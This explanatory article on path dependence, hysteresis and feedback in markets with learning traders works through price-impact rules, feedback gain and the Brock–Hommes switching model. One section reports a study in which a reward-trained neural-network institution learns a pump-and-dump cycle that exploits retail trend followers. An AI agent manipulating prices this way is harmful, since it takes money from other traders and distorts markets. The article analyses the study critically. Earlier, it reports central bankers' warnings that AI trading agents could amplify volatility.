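# Path dependence and hysteresis in markets moved by learning traders

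## Equilibrium, stability and memory in a market that its traders move

In economics, a process is path dependent when its later outcomes depend on the order or detail of earlier events, and not only on present outside conditions. Hysteresis is the lasting form of path dependence, in which a temporary cause leaves the system in a different state after the cause has gone. Both ideas apply to financial markets because traders learn from prices and, by trading, change the prices that they and others learn from next. The effect of placing one large order on a Monday instead of a Tuesday may die out within hours, or it may grow until two otherwise identical markets have quite separate histories.

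Much of standard finance rules out path dependence by assumption. Lamba (2010), in *How sensitive are equilibrium pricing models to real-world distortions?*, points out that in the usual model of a share price, geometric Brownian motion, the price depends only on the date and the running total of news so far. The order in which the news arrived makes no difference. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, assume instead that investors respond to the path of prices as well as to current conditions. For instance, an investor who hates to sell at a loss behaves differently at the same price depending on what they paid.

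Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden has expressed concern that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, made a similar point in November 2026 and added that the agents could threaten liquidity, the ease with which others can trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). However, volatility is separate from lasting memory, since a market can swing violently and return to its earlier level, or move quietly to a new level and stay there.

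### One round of trading

In each trading round, traders decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing based on their cash, their holdings and their beliefs about what the asset is worth or where its price is heading. Buy and sell orders rarely match in size, and the surplus on one side moves the price, an effect known as price impact. The new price makes everyone who already holds the asset richer or poorer. It also changes traders' beliefs, because they treat the move as evidence. Traders start the next round with this changed wealth and these changed beliefs.

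The survey *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* covers simulations that compute prices from the decisions of many simulated traders. In one of these, the Lux–Marchesi model, an imbalance between demand and supply moves the price, and the price move leads traders to switch strategies, which produces the next imbalance. Positive feedback pushes the price further in the direction it has just moved, as when a rise attracts buyers who expect it to continue. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes this as one way bubbles can form. Traders who sell because the asset now looks expensive create negative feedback, which pushes the price back.

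The market state is every quantity on which the next round depends. In geometric Brownian motion, that is just the price. In Lamba's alternative market, each slow-moving investor either owns the asset or does not, and has a lower and an upper price threshold for switching. Each switch moves the price slightly, which may push it past another investor's threshold. Lamba simulated 100,000 such investors, so the market state includes 200,000 thresholds as well as the price and the list of who owns the asset. Two such markets with the same price can respond very differently to the same news if one of them has thousands of thresholds just below that price.

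Thresholds also give the simplest example of hysteresis, which Lamba takes from manufacturing. A firm converts a factory to make a product once the product's price reaches a certain level, but because conversion costs money, the firm doesn't convert it back until the price has fallen well below that level. Suppose the two levels are 12 and 8. If the price goes from 10 to 13 and back to 10, a factory that wasn't making the product at first will be making it at the end, so the current price alone doesn't determine what the factory is doing.

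### Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether the market gets there

An equilibrium is a state that the market's own rules leave unchanged. (Lamba uses the word more strictly, for a state that depends only on present outside conditions.) Whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether the market reaches it are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

In 1954, Kenneth Arrow, Gerard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved that an equilibrium exists in a very general model of an economy. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) outlines the proof. It uses a rule that starts with any list of prices, one for each good, then raises the price of each good in short supply and lowers the price of each good in surplus. A theorem of topology guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged, and at those prices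 no good is in shortage or surplus. The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras had proposed that a market might find such prices by repeating a similar adjustment, which he called groping (*tâtonnement*). Economists eventually found that, in general, this process can cycle without ever coming near the equilibrium, so the rule used to prove that an equilibrium exists may not lead to it.

Uniqueness needs an extra condition. For a single good, it is enough that excess demand, the amount by which demand exceeds supply, always falls as the price rises, because it can then be zero at only one price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, give the equivalent condition for many learning agents, each of which moves its strategy in the direction that raises its own profit. There is only one equilibrium if, for any two states of the market, the agents' desired moves differ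 in a way that would bring the two states closer together.

An equilibrium is stable if the market returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the market ends up there. The strongest property of this kind is global asymptotic stability, which Bichler and colleagues define by two conditions. A market that starts near enough to the equilibrium must stay near it, and a market that starts anywhere must converge to it. Whether a learning market has this property depends partly on the learning rate, which is how strongly an agent changes its behaviour after each new result. Agents overshoot or oscillate when the rate is too high and converge slowly when it is very low.

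Whether a market reaches equilibrium also depends on what its agents take into account. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, studied firms that learn how much to produce. When each firm allowed for its own effect on the price and adjusted its output in fixed proportion to the profit it expected to gain, chaos could appear even with two firms and one product. In a related market where firms treat the price as given and divide their spending according to what each product earned in the last round, spending converges to equilibrium from any positive starting point. These firms are producers, not share traders, but in both settings knowing the equilibrium is not enough to predict the path the market will take.

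### A rule with one number in it

A single line of arithmetic is enough to show how the same kind of equilibrium can attract paths or repel them. Take

x(t+1) = 1 − a·x(t)²

where x is the present state, t counts the rounds and a sets the strength of the reaction. This is an illustration and not a market model. It has no orders or wealth in it, x can be negative, and nobody has estimated a from trading data.

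A fixed point, the equivalent of an equilibrium, is a value that the rule returns unchanged. Solving x = 1 − a·x² with a = 0.5 gives a fixed point of about 0.732. Near that value the rule multiplies any small deviation by about −0.732, so the deviation changes sign each round and shrinks by about a quarter. At a = 1.9, the only fixed point in the range that the path visits, from −0.9 to 1, is about 0.509. The multiplier there is about −1.93, so a small deviation still changes sign each round but nearly doubles in size.

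The following table gives the paths from two starting points that differ by one thousandth.

| Round | a = 0.5, from 0.300 | a = 0.5, from 0.301 | a = 1.9, from 0.300 | a = 1.9, from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.846 | 0.831 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 0.706 | −0.084 | −0.258 |
| 10 | 0.718 | 0.718 | −0.850 | −0.448 |
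| 11 | 0.742 | 0.742 | −0.372 | 0.618 |

With the weak reaction, the two paths agree to three decimals after one round, and by round 25 both are at 0.732. With the strong reaction, they stay close for about five rounds, but by round 11 the gap is 0.99, more than half the width of the range. Neither path involves any randomness. When x moves away from equilibrium, the strong reaction pushes it back so hard that it lands further away on the other side, until the squared term brings it back into the range. Negative feedback alone can therefore make a system unstable if it is strong enough.

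Between these two settings, the fixed point loses its stability at a = 0.75. As a rises from there to about 1.40, most paths settle into a cycle of two values, then four, then eight. An unstable equilibrium is therefore necessary for chaos here, but not sufficient.

The usual measure of the separation is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby paths move apart, on a logarithmic scale. A negative exponent means that they close up. At a = 0.5 it is the logarithm of 0.732, or about −0.31 per round. At a = 1.9 the gap in the table grew 990-fold in eleven rounds, an average of 0.63 per round, or a factor of nearly 1.9 each time. (The exponent proper is the long-run average for an extremely small gap, so eleven rounds give only a rough idea of it.)

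Theorists often prove a different property, Li–Yorke chaos, named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system has this property if there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but always separate again. When two such paths nearly meet, an observer cannot tell which one the system will follow next.

The rule is chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense at both a = 1.9 and a = 1.76. At a = 1.76, however, almost every path settles into a cycle of three values, because the starting points that lead to irregular motion are so sparse that a random choice would miss them. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos therefore does not show that a market's typical paths are irregular. Deterministic chaos in the practical sense is bounded, non-repeating motion without randomness in which nearby starting points separate quickly. Evidence for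 it should include a positive Lyapunov exponent along typical paths.

### Four mechanisms behind similar charts

A price may drop after a burst of selling and then move irregularly below its old level for months. The informative test of why this happens, which only a simulation allows, is to run two copies of the market with the same outside news and random draws, disturb one briefly, and compare what follows. A price chart alone does not show the cause, and neither does variation between repeated runs of an experiment. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), where language models traded an asset with one another, some mixtures of models gave different price behaviour from run to run, while others produced a bubble every time. More than one mechanism could explain either result.

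When a market moves chaotically around a single unstable equilibrium, a disturbed copy of it never permanently rejoins the undisturbed one. Uchiyama (2023), in *Odd period cycles and ergodic properties in price dynamics*, analysed Walras's groping for one good in an economy of two consumers. In the numerical example, the only equilibrium price is 1, and chaos sets in once the speed of adjustment passes about 2.78. At a speed of 3.61, the price ranges between 0.19 and 15.58, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.588. At that rate, an error of one millionth in the starting price takes between 23 and 24 rounds to grow to the size of the equilibrium price, and measuring the starting price a thousand times more accurately adds about 12 rounds.

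Yet the long-run average price is about 4.5 from almost every starting point. In this kind of chaos, a small, brief disturbance changes every later price but not the long-run average, so the market has no lasting memory in its statistics. The average is also more than four times the equilibrium price, which makes it a very poor estimate of equilibrium.

Slow, noisy return to one stable equilibrium can look just as irregular. Suppose a price closes 1% of its distance from equilibrium each round while random orders keep disturbing it. Half of any disturbance remains after 69 rounds and a tenth after 229. The price will typically be about seven times as far from equilibrium as a single random order would move it, which may look like a trend or a new level on a chart. But the gap between the two copies shrinks by 1% a round however large the noise is, because both receive the same noise.

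If a single equilibrium attracts the market from every starting point, the market cannot have permanent memory. A temporary cause only moves it to another starting point, and once the cause has gone, the market returns towards the same equilibrium. But the return can take a long time, so memory can still be long-lasting. Lamba notes that economists often use "hysteresis" for this persistence of deviations, and distinguishes it from the hysteresis of the factory, which waiting does not undo.

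If there are several stable outcomes, the copies may diverge permanently. A small disturbance still dies away, but one large enough to move the market into another basin of attraction leaves it there, just as the price of 13 left the factory running. Unlike a chaotic market, this one can be predicted well most of the time, because nearby starting points stay together unless they lie on opposite sides of a boundary between basins.

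The remaining mechanism is the easiest to overlook because the market has exactly one equilibrium price at every moment. *Queueing Theoretic Approaches to Financial Price Fluctuations* (Bayraktar, Horst and Sircar, 2008) describes a model by Hans Föllmer and Martin Schweizer in which each trader compares the proposed price with a personal reference level, buying if the price is lower and selling if it is higher. Some also trade because they need cash or have cash to invest. For given reference levels, one price balances all the orders, and it is roughly a weighted average of those levels. But the levels can change. If every trader takes the last price as the reference, a single urgent purchase raises the price, the higher price becomes everyone's reference, and the rise persists unless an equal sale cancels it.

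The resulting chart is a random walk, with the same mathematical form as the geometric Brownian motion that Lamba uses as the example of a price without memory. The two differ in what caused the price to move, which the chart doesn't show. After news moves the price permanently, the price reflects a condition that still holds, but after an urgent purchase does so, it reflects only a past event. Wealth can drift as beliefs do, because traders who have gained can place larger orders in the next round and so pull the balancing price towards their own view.

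In the Föllmer–Schweizer model, price drift is temporary if traders keep some independent estimate of the asset's value, because their orders then draw the price back. Bayraktar and colleagues also report on a version with trend followers, in which the price settles into one long-run pattern of fluctuation if trend following is weak enough. In a related model with strong interaction among traders, several long-run patterns are possible, and the one the market ends up in is random. A market can therefore have permanent memory even if its equilibrium price is unique in every round. Ruling out permanent memory requires the whole market state to return, including the wealth and beliefs that determine the next price.

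## How trades move prices and the move feeds back

Every market model needs a rule that turns orders into a price. The rule affects stability because it determines how far the price moves when traders react to the last price change, and so the size of the change they react to next.

### Four pricing rules

Under full market clearing, the model calculates how much every trader would buy or sell at each possible price and sets the price so that purchases equal sales. An order's price impact then depends on how much other traders change their net sales when the price changes. If a one-dollar rise increases their net sales by 1,000 shares, an extra buy order for 500 shares raises the price by 50 cents.

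In other models, the price responds directly to net order flow, which is purchases minus sales. In the linear version, the price change is a constant, λ, times the net flow. Economists call the constant Kyle's lambda, after Albert Kyle, whose 1985 model explains why order flow moves the price. In his model, one trader knows what the asset is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker, who takes the other side of their orders, sees only the net flow. Net buying might come from the informed trader, so the market maker raises the price to the best estimate of the asset's value given that flow. With one round of trading, λ = σ_v/(2σ_u), where σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ_u that of the uninformed orders. If σ_v is $2 and σ_u is 10,000 shares, net buying of 5,000 shares raises the price by 50 cents.

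Under square-root impact, the price change grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

The constant-product pool comes from cryptocurrency exchanges. A program holds a reserve x of the asset and a reserve y of cash, quotes the price y/x, and accepts any trade that leaves x times y unchanged. If a trader deposits cash d, the cash reserve rises to y + d and the asset reserve falls to xy/(y + d). The new price is (1 + d/y)² times the old one, so the logarithm of the price rises by 2 log(1 + d/y). Without fees, a deposit of 10% of the cash reserve raises the price by 21%, and selling the purchased asset back restores the old price exactly.

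The following table compares three of the rules, scaled so that an order of one unit moves the price by 1% under each.

| Order size | Linear | Square root | Constant-product pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 4.03% |
| 16 | 16% | 4% | 16.6% |

The pool is nearly linear until orders become large. The square-root rule is gentler on large orders but much harsher on tiny ones.

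### What a large order does to the price

Investors usually split a large order into many small "child" orders and trade them over hours or days. Researchers call the whole a metaorder, and the square-root law describes its average effect:

I = c·σ·√(Q/V)

where I is the relative price change, σ the daily volatility, Q the size of the metaorder, V the daily trading volume and c a number of order one. With c = 1 and a volatility of 2%, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by 0.4%.

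Public data do not show which trades belong to the same metaorder, so researchers have to reconstruct metaorders. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) divides recorded trades among imaginary traders. For about three million artificial metaorders in Eurostoxx futures, price impact grew with the square root of metaorder size over a 10,000-fold range of sizes. The results were noisy for metaorders below about five millionths of daily volume, where impact may be linear.

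Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reconstructed metaorders in Apple shares and estimated c at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. A square-root curve fitted much better than a straight line. But Vasaikar fixed the exponent at one half in advance, so the study compares a few shapes and does not measure the exponent.

There is no consensus on what causes the square-root impact law, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes. One proposal, by Bonart, starts from the fact that a random walk of n steps typically ends at a distance proportional to √n from its start. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that this typical distance is different from the average displacement, which is zero for a random walk without drift. Bonart's argument therefore has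 to assume that the average impact is as large as the typical distance and has the same sign as the order, which is most of what needs explaining.

Data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange point to a more mechanical origin. According to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), each child order moves the price by an amount proportional to the square root of its own size, and this impact then fades in proportion to one over the square root of the time elapsed. Suppose an investor trades n child orders of size q at regular intervals. Soon after the last one, the impacts add up to roughly

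√q·(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n) ≈ 2√(nq)

which is proportional to the square root of the whole order, nq. The law for metaorders therefore depends on the fading.

A model that applies the square root to each day's orders and leaves out the fading makes the price path-dependent even if no trader learns. Suppose buying 100 shares raises the price by 10 cents, so buying 25 raises it by 5. A trader who buys 25 shares on each of four days raises the price by 20 cents, then lowers it by only 10 by selling all 100 in one day. The trader now owns nothing, but the price is 10 cents higher than at the start. Under linear impact, every such round trip returns the price to where it began.

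The law also describes one investor's metaorder, not the net flow of the whole market. *The Subtle Interplay* treats average price changes as locally linear in net flow and examines how both regularities can hold.

### How far a dollar moves the whole market

The impact of a child order fades slowly, with the second halving taking four times as long as the first. A lasting shift of money into shares, however, can have a lasting effect on prices. Gabaix and Koijen (2023), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimate that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the US stock market by about $5. An earlier version (2021) gave a range of $3 to $8. When they surveyed economists before releasing the work, the median answer was zero.

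The effect is so large because many funds keep a nearly fixed share of their money in equities. Suppose one fund owns the entire stock market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and must hold 80% of its assets in shares. Savers add $1.25, and the fund tries to put $1 of it into shares. No one else has shares to sell, so the price rises. But the rise increases the fund's total assets, so it needs still more shares to reach 80%. It reaches 80% only when the shares are worth $85 and its total assets are worth $106.25, so $1 of intended purchases has added $5 of market value.

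Gabaix and Koijen estimated the effect from changes in large institutions' holdings that common factors could not explain. They added up these changes, weighted by size, and measured how the market moved with them. The effect appears to last a long time, which they attribute to the lasting change in demand and not necessarily to any information in it. This is not hysteresis, because the cause is still present. In their model, impact is linear and symmetric, so taking a dollar out again removes the $5 of market value that investing it added.

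Other estimates are smaller. Hartzmark and Solomon (2025), in *Market-Wide Predictable Price Pressure*, studied dividend payments, which bring no news because companies announce them weeks ahead. Market returns were still higher on days with large payments, when investors had cash to reinvest, and the implied effect was $1.90 per dollar. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, used a theory of how individual orders move prices and also derived an effect of order one.

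Critics question whether the usual methods of estimating investors' sensitivity to price measure the right quantity. *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (van Binsbergen, David and Opp, 2025) shows that these methods can misstate that sensitivity by orders of magnitude, or even get its sign wrong, because investors also care about future prices. An investor who expects a 5% rise to last has little reason to sell, but one who expects it to reverse within a week has a strong reason. The same investor can therefore look insensitive in one test and very sensitive in another.

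The error could also mean that the true impact is larger. In the model of *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing*, the measured slope of demand is only about 40% of the true slope, so demand curves are steeper than measured and trades move prices more. Evidence from individual shares cannot settle the question. Chaudhry (2026), in a discussion of *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, puts the price effect of buying 1% of a company's shares at about 2%. But Haddad, He and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing*, explain that comparing similar shares shows only relative effects. An estimate for the whole market needs several independent sources of variation over time. The figure of $5 is therefore much less secure than the square-root law.

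### The feedback gain

The fund's reaction is an example of a general pattern. Suppose that news moves the price by 1, and that traders who follow the price respond with orders that move it by a further g. They respond to that second move as well, which adds g², then g³, and so on. If g is between 0 and 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

When traders respond to a price move, they cause another, and the feedback gain, g, is the size of the second move as a fraction of the first. If the first move is 1 and g = 0.5, the moves are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and they add up to 2. The first five add up to 1.94. At g = 0.9, the total is 10, but the first five moves add up to only 4.1, and it takes 22 to pass 9. A market with a gain near 1 therefore moves much further than the initial move and takes longer to settle. The total move is also hard to predict from an estimated gain, because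 a small error in the estimate can change it a lot. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

At g = 1, each move causes another of the same size, so the price climbs by 1 every round. Above 1, each move is larger than the last. Neither can go on forever, because followers run out of cash or other traders begin to sell. The outcome then depends on these limits, which the formula leaves out. Traders who bet against recent moves make the gain negative. At −0.5, they reduce the total move to two thirds of the original shock. Below −1, they overshoot by more each time.

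In the fund example, the gain is the 80% equity share, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Koijen (2022) gives a more general formula, in which a flow moves the price by the flow divided by 1 − θ + κδ. Here θ is the equity share, κ measures how strongly funds buy when expected returns are high, and δ is the ratio of dividends to price. The gain is then θ − κδ, which is lower when funds sell as shares become expensive. If this kind of feedback accounts for the whole effect, Hartzmark and Solomon's $1.90 corresponds to a gain of about 0.47.

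With linear impact, the gain is λ times the number of shares that followers buy for each dollar of price rise. A fall in liquidity raises λ, so it can push the gain past 1 even if no trader changes behaviour. *Can Feedback Traders Rock the Markets?* (Tambakis, 2006) models a market with both trend followers and traders who sell after large moves in either direction. In this model, zero return is a stable equilibrium only when the gain from trend following is below 1.

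A simplified version of the model in *Endogenous Market Turbulence* (Tambakis, 2006) reduces the market to the rule x(t+1) = λ·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), where x is the return and λ is now also the gain. For λ between 1 and 3, returns settle at the positive value 1 − 1/λ, so the price keeps rising at a steady rate. Above 3, returns cycle, and become chaotic only at still higher values of λ.

### Feedback when the market maker knows about it

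The followers in these examples face a mechanical price rule, but a market maker who knows that some orders only respond to past prices might give those orders less weight. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) adds two groups to Kyle's model: momentum traders, who buy after prices rise, and contrarians, who sell after prices rise. The market maker still sees only total order flow, but now has to estimate both groups' positions as well as the asset's value. In equilibrium, the informed trader maximizes profit given how the market maker sets prices, and each price is the best estimate of the asset's value given the orders so far.

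Noh proves that there is exactly one such equilibrium if the feedback is weak enough. Noh starts from Kyle's original solution and shows that a small amount of feedback shifts it smoothly without creating another solution nearby. The proof covers informed traders whose rate of buying is proportional to the gap between value and price. It gives no figure for how weak the feedback must be.

Suppose a market has only momentum traders. They add κ shares for each dollar the price rises and close their positions at rate α, and each share they hold adds G dollars to the price. Their positions then die away on average only if κG is less than α. The ratio κG/α acts as the feedback gain, and a disturbance lasts 1/(1 − κG/α) times as long as it would without feedback.

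When feedback is strong, the argument for uniqueness fails, but this does not prove that there are several equilibria. The argument repeatedly revises a guess at the informed trader's strategy, and an equilibrium is a guess that revision leaves unchanged. If revision always brings any two guesses closer together, there can be only one equilibrium. If it does not, there may still be only one. For example, the rule that replaces x with 1 − 1.9x² drives nearby paths apart but has a single fixed point in the range they visit. Noh makes this point in a remark, but states in the proposition just before it that equilibrium is not unique.

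### A trading cycle that depends on the shape of impact

With square-root impact, small orders move the price disproportionately, so the feedback gain is highest when the market is almost in balance and falls as orders grow. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, argue that this form of impact can sustain a cycle of manipulation.

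Their simulated market has 20,000 retail traders, most of whom are more likely to buy when the price has risen over the past five days. It also has one institution, controlled by a small neural network. An evolutionary search tested many versions of the network and favoured those that earned the highest return over 2,000 trading days. Each day, the price moved with the square root of net demand and drifted slightly back towards a fixed fundamental value.

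The network learned a repeating cycle. It bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for about 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, sold for about 130 days, and then waited 28 days before starting again. In 20 test runs, it completed about nine cycles on average and earned a mean return of 37.7%. Simple rules, such as buying after the price fell, earned nothing or lost money.

Herding plays almost no part in this. At the main settings, the institution's orders are about 140 times as large as the retail traders' combined imbalance. When Zhou and colleagues removed retail demand from a simplified two-equation version of the market, the price swing fell only from 2.27% to 2.17%.

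In those equations, the institution buys when its holding is below a target and buys more when the price is high. Buying more at high prices creates positive feedback, while the holding target and the drift towards fundamental value damp it. Near balance, the square-root curve is so steep that the feedback outweighs the damping and a small swing grows. As the orders get larger, each extra share moves the price less, until the damping offsets the feedback and the swing stops growing. The market then repeats the same loop, as long as the institution's capital exceeds about 1.3% of the value of the tradable shares.

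With linear impact, the slope is the same for orders of every size. At the paper's settings, it is too shallow to overcome the damping, so any swing dies out.

The condition for the cycle involves only the slope near balance, so linear impact with a large enough coefficient would also satisfy it. Calling square-root impact "necessary" is therefore too strong outside the paper's settings. Zhou and colleagues also compared linear and square-root impact in the simplified equations, and do not report retraining the institution under linear impact. The steep slope near balance is the part of the curve with the weakest empirical support, since impact may be linear for very small orders and appears to be locally linear for the market's net flow. Because the model applies the square root to each day's net demand, and the price drifts back only slowly, a round trip can move the price, which favours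 manipulation from the start.

Zhou and colleagues also contradict themselves about linear impact when only the retail traders are present. In the abstract they call that market unconditionally stable, but later they say it becomes unstable at moderate herding. Their parameters imply a gain of at most about 0.3, even at the strongest herding they tested, so the market is stable in that range. But the gain is proportional to the strength of herding, so the market is not unconditionally stable.

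Even where the cycle exists, it is not chaotic. A briefly disturbed copy of the market returns to the same cycle, though it may stay permanently ahead of or behind the original.

### Traders who ignore their own effect

An institution that large can hardly overlook its own price impact. Much of financial theory, however, assumes that traders take prices as given. In the minority game, a very simple model of competition among traders, this assumption can matter a great deal even when each trader's impact is tiny.

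In each round, each of N agents buys (+1) or sells (−1), and those on the less crowded side gain. The sum of the choices, A, is the imbalance, which represents a price move. If the agents choose by coin toss, the average of A² is N, so 10,000 agents typically produce an imbalance of about 100.

In *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, Marsili and Challet let the agents learn. Each agent keeps a score that falls after rounds of net buying and rises after rounds of net selling, and a higher score makes the agent more likely to buy. "Naive" agents update the score using A, the net buying of all N agents. The others first subtract their own choice from A, which changes the total by 1.

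As long as agents learn slowly, both naive agents and those who subtract their own choice eliminate any predictable imbalance, so A averages zero. Among naive agents, A² typically stays proportional to N, much as if they chose at random. Agents who subtract their own choice settle into two fixed groups of equal size, one always buying and the other always selling, and the imbalance disappears if N is even.

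The correction has this effect because it is the only systematic push on the scores once A averages zero. The other agents' choices then raise a score as often as they lower it, whereas subtracting an agent's own choice always favours the side the agent has just taken. This push is only of order 1/N per round, but it accumulates, so an agent who leans slightly towards buying gradually becomes a permanent buyer.

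Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, found a similar effect in a richer game, where agents choose between fixed strategies that respond to a public signal. When there are many agents relative to the number of possible signals, fluctuations fall by a finite amount if agents make even an arbitrarily small allowance for their own effect on the outcome. With fewer agents, fluctuations fall gradually as that allowance grows.

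In the simpler game, the calm outcome depends on history. Which group an agent joins depends on the starting scores, and a small change in those scores can send agents to opposite sides. The imbalance is zero either way, so the history affects who holds which position but would not show up in a price chart.

The game leaves out a lot, including the choice not to trade. A market can be unstable even when agents account for their own effect on the price. Among the producers that Cheung and colleagues studied, chaos could appear precisely when each firm did this. Stability therefore also depends on how agents turn what they know into their next action.

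## When learning traders overshoot the only equilibrium

Traders can respond to a mispriced share in the right direction and still move its price too far. If a price is $1 above equilibrium and their response lowers it by $2.50, it lands $1.50 below. A response of the same strength, 2.5 times the error, then raises it to $2.25 above. Whenever traders correct more than twice the error, the price ends up further from equilibrium each time, even if the market has no other equilibrium.

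Several models of learning produce this kind of overcorrection. Depending on the model, the market may then alternate between two prices, follow a longer cycle or become chaotic.

### Switching between forecasting rules

Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, let traders choose among simple rules for forecasting a share price. All traders agree on the share's fundamental value, the present value of its expected dividends, but they disagree about whether the price will return to it. Let x be the gap between the price and the fundamental value. Each rule forecasts the next gap as

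g·x + b

where x is the last gap that traders have seen. A rule with g = 0 and b = 0 is "fundamentalist", because it predicts that the gap will close. Trend followers have a positive g, and contrarians, who expect the price to cross to the other side of fundamental value, have a negative one. A positive b makes a rule optimistic at any price.

Traders can also earn interest on cash, and R is one plus the interest rate. They buy more shares the further their forecast exceeds the current gap multiplied by R. If there is no outside supply of shares, purchases equal sales when

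x(t) = (average forecast)/R

where the average gives each rule a weight equal to the share of traders using it. Traders then compare the latest profit, U, of each rule, after subtracting any cost of using it. The share of traders who choose rule h for the next round is

n(h) = exp(β·U(h)) / [sum of exp(β·U) over all rules]

This formula is called softmax, and β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0, traders ignore profits and spread evenly over the rules. At a very high β, nearly all of them use whichever rule has just earned the most. Hommes's *Heterogeneous Agent Models* identifies this switching as the source of the model's nonlinearity. Without it, the price would respond in fixed proportion to the last gap.

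### One round, and then a higher β

In this example, a market has fundamentalists and contrarians, with R = 1.1 and, for the contrarians, g = −1.5. Fundamentalists pay $1 a round for research. *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, by Hommes and Wagener, also makes this assumption in one example. Each trader buys one share for every dollar of expected gain after interest. In the last three rounds, the price has been $0.40 above fundamental value, $0.50 below it and $0.60 above it.

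When the price was $0.50 below fundamental value, the latest gap traders had seen was $0.40 above it. Fundamentalists forecast a gap of zero, expected a gain of $0.55 a share and bought 0.55 shares. Contrarians forecast a gap of −$0.60, expected a small loss per share held and sold 0.05 shares short. The price then rose to $0.60 above fundamental value, a gain of $1.15 a share after interest. Fundamentalists made $0.63 on the trade but had paid $1 for research, so they lost $0.37 overall. Contrarians lost $0.06, which was $0.31 less than fundamentalists lost.

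The next price depends on how strongly traders react to that $0.31. From a gap of $0.60, contrarians forecast −$0.90 and fundamentalists forecast zero.

| β | Share using the contrarian rule | Next gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −$0.41 |
| 0.5 | 54% | −$0.44 |
| 3 | 72% | −$0.59 |
| 10 | 96% | −$0.78 |

Close to fundamental value, fundamentalists gain almost nothing from their research but still pay for it, so traders abandon their stabilizing rule for the contrarian one. The contrarian share there is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which rises towards 100% as β increases. Each small gap between the price and fundamental value is the previous gap multiplied by −1.5/1.1 times that share. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is −0.85, so the price overshoots but converges. Once β passes about 1.01, the multiplier is below −1 and the equilibrium is unstable.

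Large swings make research worthwhile again, which keeps the price from moving ever further from fundamental value. At β = 2, the market settles into a cycle in which the price is $0.40 above fundamental value in one round and $0.40 below it in the next. This cycle becomes unstable at a β of about 3.08. At β = 5, the swings are $0.30 for three rounds, then grow to $0.40, $0.52, $0.68 and $0.72. By then the contrarians have lost so much that most traders switch to the fundamentalist rule, and the swings shrink to $0.31 and $0.15. Traders then stop paying for research, and the swings grow again, to $0.74 over the next six rounds.

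At β = 10, the swings collapse much more sharply, and the size of the collapse is very sensitive to the earlier path. Two paths whose swings differ in size by 0.7% can differ by 16% after one collapse. Brock and Hommes give numerical evidence that their model has chaotic attractors at high β. An attractor is a set of states that draws in nearby paths.

### When switching creates new equilibria

With contrarians, the fundamental value is the only equilibrium price at every β. For the price to stay above or below it, the average forecast would have to be on the same side as the price, but contrarians forecast the opposite side and fundamentalists forecast the fundamental value itself. This is therefore a clear case of a market failing to reach its only equilibrium.

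Trend followers can produce a different kind of instability. Suppose they have a g of 1.2, with R and the research cost as before. Near fundamental value, the multiplier is positive, and it exceeds 1 once β passes about 2.40. The price then moves away from fundamental value without overshooting. Two new equilibria appear at that value of β, one above fundamental value and one below. At β = 3, they lie $1.29 on either side of fundamental value.

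A market that starts slightly overpriced settles at the upper equilibrium, and one that starts slightly underpriced settles at the lower one. Without outside shocks, the market cannot switch between overpriced and underpriced, because the average forecast always has the same sign as the last gap. When β exceeds about 3.33, the two new equilibria also become unstable, and the price moves around one of them. Any chaos at still higher β occurs in a market with three equilibria.

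The model's equations give the cases below. In each, the rule shown competes with the fundamentalist rule, which costs money to use in every row except the last.

| Competing rule | Equilibrium prices | Effect of raising β |
|---|---|---|
| Weak trend following (g between 0 and R) | Fundamental value only | The price still returns to it |
| Strong trend following (g between R and 2R) | Fundamental value only, then three | The price settles above or below fundamental value, and later those equilibria also become unstable |
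| Strong contrarian (g between −2R and −R) | Fundamental value only | The price alternates, and then the swings vary in size |
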